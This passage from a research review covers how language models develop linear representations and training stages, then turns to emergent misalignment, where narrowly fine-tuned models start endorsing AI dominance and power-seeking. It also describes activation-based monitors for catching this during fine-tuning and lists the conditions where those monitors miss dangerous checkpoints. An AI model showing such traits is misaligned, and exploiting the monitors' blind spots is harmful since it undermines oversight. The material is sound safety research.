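| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Recall improved somewhat earlier than the probe. Correct completions reached half their final level at about step 5,000, while the probe's AUC was halfway between chance and its final value at about step 10,000. But no plateau separated the two, and both kept rising for most of the run. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a language model keeps encountering new facts, whereas their idealised network learns all its facts at once.

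The untrained network's AUC was 0.12 below chance (0.5), so the AUC of 0.59 at step 3,000 could also be noise. To control for this problem, He et al. repeated their probing experiments with shuffled and random labels, which shows how well a probe scores when there is nothing relevant to find. The entropy gap had also reached about 40% of its final value by step 3,000, so the probe gave no earlier sign than the behaviour did.

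Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the linear separation in Pythia-6.9B. The truth signal in that model becomes readable gradually over many layers. The small network therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, and they expect large models to use additional or different mechanisms.

There is better evidence for the co-occurrence hypothesis itself. In Llama 3 8B, a finished model from Meta, two false statements before a sentence about the language someone speaks made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than two true statements did. Adding the difference of means (true minus false) at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again. This suggests that the direction affects the finished model's predictions, but the experiment did not test what would fail to develop if the direction were blocked during training.

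### What a truth probe detects

In the artificial data, a statement is "true" if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually follows it in training. If most of the training text repeated a misconception, the network would memorise it, and the probe would classify a correction as false. On this account, a truth probe detects whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised, so it cannot show that the statement is correct or that the model would produce it.

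A successful probe at least reflects something the model learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B to probes trained on the same network with random weights. On statements about types of animal, the AUC was 1.0 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones.

It is more doubtful that the probe has found truth in general. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes trained on affirmative statements reverse true and false on negated ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for one that does not. In the middle layers, the direction that does not reverse explained more of this variance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain both general truth directions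 and ones specific to a subject area, which would explain why studies disagree about how well probes transfer.

The sentences used to test a probe affect when a direction seems to form. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a standard probe for moral content worked from about step 1,000 of training, but it was largely detecting morally loaded words. A probe that depended on how words combine worked only from about step 5,000. Testing a truth probe only on short affirmative sentences could likewise make the truth direction seem to form earlier than it does.

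Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't represent something linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the current player, which the first researchers to probe it hadn't tried.

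*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, while its representation of unrelated facts stays mostly the same.

### Why other concepts become linear

The cancellation mechanism applies to truth and needs a store of remembered facts. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason for concepts to become linear, based on how models calculate probabilities. If f is the final activation vector and g(y) is the output layer's row for token y, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is

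f·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose that a person's gender is independent of their rank, and that a text leaves the gender open. The odds of male against female should then be the same for royalty as for anyone else, so a well-trained model satisfies

f·(g(king) − g(queen)) = f·(g(man) − g(woman))

for every such text. The two difference vectors must then agree in all the directions that these texts' activations span.

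Independence is a strong assumption, so Jiang and colleagues also considered texts that determine the gender. After "He is the", the probability of "queen" should be close to zero, which requires a very large logit difference. They proved that if a model trains only on this part of the task, with the text vectors fixed, gradient descent keeps lengthening all the difference vectors for a concept and turns them towards the same direction. In simulations of the full task with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between such vectors was at least 0.97. Alignment in Llama 2 was weaker, but matching concepts were still more closely aligned than unrelated ones.

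Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas researchers often find directions in the middle of a model. The proofs also describe where training ends up, not how it gets there. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the whole path for a simple network that learns two concepts, such as shape and colour. They measured the cosine α between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones. Its final value is

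α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)),

where ν_x is the variation in the inputs that depends on particular combinations of shape and colour, divided by the variation due to shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, α ends at 0.82.

When shape is the stronger influence, α rises above its final value during training and then falls back. The smaller the initial weights, the closer it gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. This matters for probes, because the error of a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones is approximately

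Φ(−m·α),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is half the distance between the blue classes, in standard deviations. With m = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 5% at α = 0.82 and 27% at α = 0.3. A probe could therefore transfer less well late in training even though the model still represents the concept. Yang and colleagues confirmed several of their predictions in small image networks, but did not follow α through the pre-training of a language model.

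The training data also partly determine which concepts a model represents linearly, and when. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they looked for one linear map from the model's representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") to its representation of the answer ("trumpet"). They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's representation so that the model gave a different answer, such as "guitar".

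The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data. In OLMo-7B, edits worked over 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times each. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Across eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, it made no difference how far training had progressed when a relation reached the threshold.

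Someone who knew the contents and order of the training data could in principle count co-occurrences in advance and estimate when a relation would become linear. But the evidence is correlational, and the threshold varies between models. The estimate would also be an unreliable guide to whether the model answers correctly. At one checkpoint, edits worked 65% of the time for the country a food comes from, while the model answered 42% of such questions correctly. For the constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B answered 84% correctly, but edits worked 44% of the time. Those pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

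## Finding stages of training without knowing the mechanism

Most of the measures described so far require researchers to know which structure to look for. Several other methods use only the model's loss, weights or activations to search for points where training changes, and researchers then interpret each change.

### Measuring simplicity by volume

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages with the local learning coefficient (LLC). To define it, take weights w* at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly as

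V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some losses add a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.)

Suppose a model has a single weight w. If its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

| ε | V(ε) for w² | V(ε) for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
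| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

When ε falls by a factor of 100, the volume falls by a factor of 10 for w² but only about 3 for w⁴. A model with the loss w⁴ can tolerate larger errors in its weight.

A loss with three weights, w_1² + w_2⁴ + w_3⁴, has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is something like half the number of weights the model uses, with less sensitive weights counting for less. A lower value means a simpler solution. Making the loss steeper by a constant factor doesn't change the LLC. For a loss of 100w², V(ε) is 0.2ε^(1/2), which is a smaller volume than for w² but has the same exponent.

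The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. According to this theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

n·loss + λ·log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 292 and 461, so the learner favours the simple solution. With 40,000 examples, they are 906 and 530, so it favours the complex one. The learner should switch quite suddenly somewhere between those two sizes.

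Neural networks train by gradient descent instead, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand the general connection between the two. By analogy, they expect the LLC to level off when a network settles briefly near one solution, and they treat these plateaus as boundaries between stages.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a transition that resembles this trade-off. Each training sequence contained inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule from a fixed set. When the set had an intermediate number of rules, the transformers first approximated ridge regression, which works for any linear rule. They then moved towards a method that is more accurate on the training rules but relies on having memorised them. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the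 balance between loss and complexity, and report that LLC estimates support the explanation.

They also found the transition without specifying either method in advance. They collected the predictions of all their models at all checkpoints and calculated the main directions in which those predictions varied. The second direction matched the difference between the two methods, but they had to know both methods to recognise what it meant.

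### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a model with millions of weights. Researchers estimate the LLC by taking a random walk from a checkpoint. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where nβ sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. With nβ = 100 and no pull, the average loss is 0.005 for w² and 0.0025 for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, as they should be.

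The pull keeps the walk from moving to a different solution, but it also makes the estimate depend on steepness, which the LLC itself does not depend on. If the pull's strength is also 100, the estimate for w² falls from 0.50 to 0.33, while the estimate for 100w² stays close to 0.50.

A bigger difficulty is that a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at a minimum. The walk may reach weights with a lower loss than where it started, which can make the formula give a negative number. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull produced stable estimates throughout training. But the definition of the LLC doesn't apply at such a checkpoint, so stability doesn't show that the estimates are correct. The team suggests that the estimates may describe a different loss surface, where the current weights are at a critical point, and leaves the theory as an open problem. For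 now, the curve is best treated as an empirical signal.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues found the pauses by smoothing the LLC curve and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was at or near zero, then searched each stage for changes in the model.

Their language model had two layers, no MLPs and about three million parameters. It trained on ordinary text and went through five stages.

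| Steps | Change in behaviour | Change in structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone | None reported |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens | Starts to use token positions; heads of the future induction circuit begin to share directions in the residual stream |
| 6,500–8,500 | None reported separately | Two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the previous token |
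| 8,500–17,000 | Learns more from its context | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

None of these boundaries is clearly visible in the loss curve, unlike some in the second model Hoogland and colleagues studied. The early stages fit what Ge and colleagues found when they used crosscoders to study Pythia, which learned the frequencies of tokens and token pairs before most of its features formed. In the first model, the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were developing. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why this happened.

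The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained on linear regression. Each sequence followed a newly drawn linear rule with some noise, and the model had to infer the rule from the examples to predict the next output.

| Steps | Change in behaviour | Change in structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Learns to predict roughly zero, the best guess without context | None reported |
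| 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples | Near the end, embeddings use fewer dimensions and some heads attend to the same positions whatever the input |
| 40,000–126,000 | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones | Many weights in the final normalisation layer fall to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | The same trend continues | The collapse spreads to earlier normalisation layers |
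| After 320,000 | None found | None found |

The loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the later two. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model got worse on unusual inputs, but someone monitoring only the loss would have missed this because the model kept improving on typical ones. The LLC fell strikingly over the same period, which could have prompted a closer look but would not have shown what was wrong.

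These matches are weaker evidence than they appear in the tables. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and with enough measures, something is likely to change in almost any long stretch of training. The boundaries also don't separate events cleanly, since attention to the previous token rose during both the third and fourth stages of the language model's training. Hoogland and colleagues left it to future work to test, by intervening, whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

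### Applying the LLC to single heads

Barez and colleagues describe two refined versions of the LLC that Wang and others published in 2025. The weight-refined LLC varies only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code.

Wang and others applied both to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The curves for different heads diverged during training, and heads with the same function had similar curves and final values. On code, disturbing the induction heads raised the loss much more than disturbing certain first-layer heads. Those first-layer heads belonged to a previously undocumented circuit that handles multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that may have other tokens between them, as in "neither … nor". Heads with higher values tended to memorise more multigrams, and those with lower values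 to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

A prefix-matching score can find only induction heads, because researchers define it by what those heads do. The refined LLC can group heads before researchers know their functions, but they still have to work out what each group does. The refined LLC also takes a lot of computation, and according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far used it only on toy models. Computing even the ordinary LLC for Hoogland and colleagues' small language model took about 200 hours of GPU time.

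### Splitting the loss by example and direction

The LLC gives one number for the whole model or for a chosen part of it. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead look for groups of examples whose loss falls together. They used their method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), to separate carrying a digit from the other skills in three-digit addition.

POLCA divides the change in each example's loss among several directions in weight space. If θ_t is the vector of weights at checkpoint t, the change in the loss on example x due to movement along direction b is approximately

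(b·∇L(x; θ_t)) · (b·(θ_{t+1} − θ_t)),

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the gradient of an example's loss is −3 along one and 2 along the other. The two contributions are −0.3 and +0.2. The example's loss falls by only 0.1, which hides a larger improvement along one direction.

With POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions along which the loss curves most at successive checkpoints. For each direction, they add up an example's contributions over training to get a curve, then group examples with similar curves. They date sudden changes with the formula Chen and colleagues used for BERT. On the addition task, they compare POLCA with simpler ways of grouping the model's output tokens.

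| Method | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a sudden change after the average loss had flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The middle column somewhat favours POLCA because it reports the best group. POLCA forms a separate set of groups for every direction, which gives it more chances of a high score. But the result doesn't depend on searching all of them, since one of the top two directions gave a group in which 90% of tokens involved a carry.

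They also trained a language model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the curve for similar phrases that do not rename anything, such as list items, moved the opposite way. Some groups changed suddenly along a direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

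However, the number of these changes that POLCA finds depends partly on what it discards. It drops directions along which the average loss rises, and then, for each remaining direction, drops the tokens whose own loss rises along it. This second step removed about half of the Wikipedia tokens per direction. A group's sudden improvement along one direction may therefore have little effect on how well the model predicts those tokens. Larger models would also need a way to choose directions that takes less compute, and their checkpoints may be too far apart to show when the curves change.

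### When a cloud of activations can split

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal computed only from activations. During training, Yang fits a small clustering model to the network's activations without letting it influence the network. The clustering model has several prototypes, or cluster centres, and a precision β. With a higher β, each prototype covers a narrower region.

The theory starts with all the prototypes at the average activation and asks when they would separate. Suppose the activations have one dimension, with mean 0 and variance σ², and two prototypes move from 0 to m and −m. For small m, the clustering model's loss changes by about

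(βm²/2)·(1 − βσ²).

While βσ² is below 1, separating raises the loss, so the prototypes stay together. Above 1, separating lowers it. With more dimensions, the variance that matters is the largest along any direction, so the critical precision is

β_c = 1/(largest variance).

Yang treats the moment when β/β_c passes 1 as the emergence of a concept. At that moment, a single stable state gives way to several, a change called a bifurcation.

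The ratio can pass 1 even when the activations form one long cloud with no separate groups, because the formula depends only on how widely they spread. β comes from the clustering model, so that model's starting point and learning rate also affect when the ratio crosses 1. When Yang attached the clustering model directly to the activations of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 from the start and never visibly crossed it.

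Yang also tested the signal on networks trained on modular addition, a task that can produce grokking. The ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main comparison, but in most configurations the networks that generalised did so thousands of steps later. In three runs without weight decay, the ratio passed 1 just as early and ended higher than in any network that generalised, yet these networks did not generalise within 50,000 steps. As with several other warning signals for grokking, passing 1 did not guarantee generalisation.

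Yang argues that the ratio and the strength of weight decay together predict whether a network will grok and roughly when. In further runs, the average time to generalise rose from 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1 to 147,000 with a weight decay of 0.1. But the crossing came at almost the same step whatever the weight decay, so the forecast of timing comes from the weight decay and a formula that Yang fitted to these runs. Training on 50% of the pairs instead of 30% reduced the average time to 1,250 steps, which a formula based only on weight decay would not predict.

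Tests on image models suggest that the ratio can reveal a change in training earlier than ordinary measures can. Yang made two mild changes to the training of a network that learns from images without labels. In both cases, the ratio differed from that of the unmodified run by epoch 2, while the accuracy of the network's image clusters differed only from around epoch 10. By epoch 50, accuracy was 55% in the unmodified network, 25% in one modified network and 70% in the other, so the early difference in the ratio did not indicate whether a change was good or bad. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

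The paper's most direct forecast concerns sparse autoencoders. Yang trained them for 20,000 steps on the activations of a fully trained Pythia-160M and measured the purity of each feature. Purity is the share of a feature's 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. The tenth of features with the highest purity at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 by chance. Purity at step 1,000 and at the end of training correlated at 0.41, and the pattern held across three seeds and several dictionary sizes. The result is useful for people who train sparse autoencoders, but it does not show when Pythia itself formed the features. It also supports the theory only indirectly, because features could keep their early advantage without a bifurcation.

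### Whether the boundaries agree

The LLC stages are fairly repeatable within one set-up. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. The language model went through the first four stages in every run, but in three of the five runs its last stage split into two. The regression model went through all five of its stages in every run, with very little variation. The runs for each task shared an architecture and data, so their agreement doesn't show that other models would go through the same stages.

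The boundaries also depend on four choices that Hoogland and colleagues list: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as a pause. The scale makes no difference where the slope is exactly zero, but it can change whether a small slope counts as a pause. At step 100,000, for example, a slope of 0.00001 per step looks flat, but it equals a slope of 1 against the natural logarithm of the step. Once researchers have fixed these settings, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

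Different measures can give different stage boundaries for the same run. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with standard curvature measures on the regression model, and the curvature measures showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000, the LLC rose while curvature fell. They take this as a reason to prefer the LLC, because the steepest directions dominate the curvature measures and can hide finer changes. They may be right, but no independent record of the true stages exists to check either measure against.

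Researchers do know the mechanism for modular addition, which allows a rough comparison. Nanda and colleagues divided their main run at epoch 1,400, when the Fourier circuit began to form, and epoch 9,400, when cleanup began. In Yang's very similar networks, which also add modulo 113, the ratio passed 1 at about step 39, before the networks finished memorising their training pairs at around step 300. Yang's crossing therefore does not mark either of the transitions that Nanda and colleagues found.

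Researchers have not yet used any of these methods to predict a stage of language model training. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition. POLCA needs the complete run, because it selects directions and examples by how much their loss changed between the start and the end. Researchers could compute the LLC during training, but they could recognise a pause only once the curve had levelled off. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a pause at about step 6,500 would have been evidence that one stage was ending, but not that an induction circuit would form next.

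## Misaligned traits that appear during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a better setting than pre-training for testing early warnings. The model already represents many of the concepts researchers want to follow, so they can extract the relevant directions before the run begins. Restricted loss and crosscoders, in contrast, depend on the finished model. Fine-tuning runs are also short enough to repeat across models, datasets and seeds, so researchers can count false alarms as well as successes.

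### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that such models can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. They add that later studies found the effect in several model families and after training on bad medical or financial advice.

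*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effect through training by applying Betley and colleagues' scoring rules at every checkpoint. The model answers 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for if it had one wish. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Refusals, unrelated code and answers that score below 50 for coherence do not count. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment, and Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when this rate exceeds 6%.

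Small differences in the rules can change how a checkpoint is classified. If 60 of the 72 answers count and four of those are misaligned, the rate is 6.7%, so the checkpoint is classified as dangerous. Askin and colleagues use similar cut-offs but divide by all the answers, which would give 5.6%.

Chance also affects whether a checkpoint is classified as dangerous. When all 72 answers count, five misaligned answers are enough for that classification. If the answers are independent, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4% would appear dangerous about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would appear safe about 31% of the time. The step at which a run first becomes dangerous is therefore uncertain even before it is compared with an internal signal.

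### Persona vectors and screening data before training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, the kind of direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later traced through pre-training. The original method also takes a difference of means over filtered responses, but the responses come from contrasting prompts based on a plain-language description of the trait. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vector for malice, they generated 1,000 pairs of malicious and helpful responses for each model and averaged the activations over the response tokens.

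Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning, intended or not, correlate strongly with shifts in the model's activations along the matching vector. This makes the vector useful for monitoring, but the correlation alone does not show that the activations shift before the behaviour changes.

A second use of the vectors does come first. Before fine-tuning, researchers can project the training data onto a persona vector to find data that would induce the trait. If v is the vector, scaled to length 1, and h_i is the average activation on the response in training example i, the example's score is

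v·h_i.

Suppose ordinary responses score about 1.0 on the malice vector, and a dataset of 1,000 examples averages 1.4. The higher average is a reason to check individual scores. If 900 examples score 1.0 and the other 100 average 5.0, a developer could inspect or remove those 100. According to Barez and colleagues, the projection identifies both risky datasets and risky individual examples.

The score is computed before training begins, so it forecasts which trait a dataset will induce, though not at which step the trait will appear. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also steered the model along the vector during fine-tuning, which limited how much of the trait it acquired. This result is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation.

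Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues studied related features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Barez and colleagues report that these features, read from a model's activations, predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues group this work with studies that find a shared representation in already misaligned models, and contrast it with tracking a model across checkpoints. A feature that distinguishes misaligned models after fine-tuning can help diagnose misalignment, but it may not change early enough for developers to stop a run.

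### Seven directions taken before fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues followed seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that express the opposite. For harmlessness, they told the model in one prompt to refuse requests that could cause harm, and in its counterpart to help whatever the consequences. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side, then took the difference between the two means and scaled it to length 1. They read every activation at the last token of the input, before the model began its answer.

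All seven directions come from one layer of the model before fine-tuning. The researchers chose this layer by adding the directions to the activations at several candidate layers and looking for one where this strongly changed the model's responses without making them incoherent.

During fine-tuning, they saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and ran it on 115 neutral prompts, which included technical questions, casual conversation and requests for emotional support. If h̄_k is the average activation at checkpoint k and d_t is the direction for trait t, the drift along that trait is

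Δ_t(k) = d_t·(h̄_k − h̄_0) / ‖h̄_0‖,

where h̄_0 is the average before fine-tuning. Dividing by its length makes different models comparable, because these lengths varied by a factor of about 80. Suppose h̄_0 has length 20 and its projection onto the harmlessness direction is 5. If the projection falls to 2 by step 50, the drift is −3/20, or −0.15. Each checkpoint therefore has seven numbers.

The correspondence problem remains, because fine-tuning can change how the model represents honesty. A fall along the original honesty direction may therefore not accurately measure how much less honest the model has become. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven numbers together as coordinates, not as separate measurements of seven traits.

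They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on 1,000 examples at a time, using three seeds. The main runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, a mixture that includes some harmful requests the model obeys, bad medical advice, and ordinary school mathematics. They held out three others for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

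### One axis explains most of the drift

Seven numbers described the drift, but a single axis explained 78.6% of its variance across the final checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs. Models that moved along this axis mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. When the researchers left out any one calibration dataset and recomputed the axis, its cosine similarity with the original was still about 0.99 or higher.

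Some of this simplicity arises because the chosen directions overlap. The direction for harmlessness points partly away from the one for power-seeking, so a change along one usually brings a change along the other. To account for this, Nghiem and colleagues replaced each drift with a random one of the same size and projected it onto the same seven directions. In 95% of these simulations, the main axis explained at most 54.5% of the variance. The real figure is about 24 percentage points higher.

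Position on this axis is not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two Llama runs ended at about the same point, 0.49 from the start, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. The two runs did differ in their full sets of seven drifts. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics also moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

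Another experiment used the same prompts about extreme sports in two training sets, one with responses that endorsed reckless behaviour and one with responses that took safety seriously. Each model trained on one set. Average misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% after the dangerous training and at most 0.5% after the safe training. The safe training still moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, so a warning system based only on distance would have to allow for large harmless shifts.

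### Detecting misalignment at held-out checkpoints

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regressor that predicts a checkpoint's misalignment rate from its seven drifts. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

They tested it on 468 held-out checkpoints, 13 from each of 36 runs. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC (the same measure as the truth probes' AUC) was 0.989. The simpler signals they tried on the same checkpoints did worse.

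| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Movement along the malice persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits matters as well as their number. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. Fewer than seven traits may be enough, though. A version with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, which the researchers chose using the calibration data, made the same decisions as the seven-trait version.

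The results also hold under other ways of scoring behaviour. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the same models as dangerous among the 36 finished ones. The monitor's alarms matched the results of a separate 140-prompt safety test at 96.4% of checkpoints.

The headline figures should be read with caution because the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs and so are not independent. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed is 0.4% to 3.6%. The random forest was also the best of three methods on the held-out data. The three had been about equally accurate on the calibration data at the 6% threshold, but on the held-out data a linear regressor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

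The held-out data were fairly similar to the calibration data. All the dangerous held-out runs involved bad advice or misinformation, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested the monitor on them, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In a later analysis, they removed every advice dataset from calibration but added the reckless sports responses, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints. When they left out the sports data too, it missed 68.0%. The calibration data apparently have to include enough runs in which the model became dangerous, but they do not have to cover the same subject as the new data.

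### When the alarm comes

Nghiem and colleagues defined lead time as the step at which the measured misalignment rate first exceeded 6% minus the step at which the predicted rate first did. Both rates exceeded 6% in 24 of the 36 held-out runs. In the other 12 runs, all on number sequences, neither rate did.

The alarm preceded the crossing by a mean of 0.4 steps and a median of 0. It came before the crossing in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The paper correctly states in its list of contributions that the monitor fires at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 runs, but in 16 of those 20 runs a behavioural test at the same checkpoint would also have found the problem.

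Checkpoints were 10 steps apart and the reported leads ranged from −10 to +20 steps, so each of the four late alarms was one checkpoint late. The mean lead of 0.4 steps implies that the four early alarms led by 50 steps in total, so three led by one checkpoint and one by two.

These few checkpoints also account for all the monitor's errors. An alarm that comes one checkpoint late misses one dangerous checkpoint, so the late alarms produce the four misses. The five false alarms are the checkpoints that the early alarms covered while the measured rate was still below 6%. If the monitor had made no errors, its lead time would have been exactly zero in every run.

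The researchers fitted the regressor to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so it estimates how misaligned the model is now. To forecast misalignment, it would have to be trained, for example, to predict the rate at step 60 from the drift at step 30, using runs that stay safe as well as runs that don't. The early alarms may contain some advance information, since all of them came in runs that later became dangerous. On risky financial advice, the mean lead was 10 steps for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. But the behavioural test had at most 72 usable answers, so its timing can be expected to be off by about one checkpoint.

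The monitor takes less compute than the behavioural test. At each checkpoint, it runs the model once on each of the 115 prompts, computes seven projections and calls the regressor once. For the behavioural test, the model has to write 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each, and GPT-4o has to judge each answer twice. A developer who would otherwise test behaviour only at the end of a run could use the monitor at checkpoints during the run to decide when to test sooner, and would then get an earlier warning.

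However, the calibration takes a lot of work. Each model needed 12 labelled runs, with a behavioural test at all 156 checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues expect this work to be worthwhile for developers, who would fine-tune the same model many times.

### Where the monitor needs recalibration

The monitor is much less reliable when training differs from the runs used to calibrate it. Nghiem and colleagues tried several such changes.

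| Change | Missed, original calibration | Safe flagged, original calibration | Missed, recalibrated | Safe flagged, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 5.9% |

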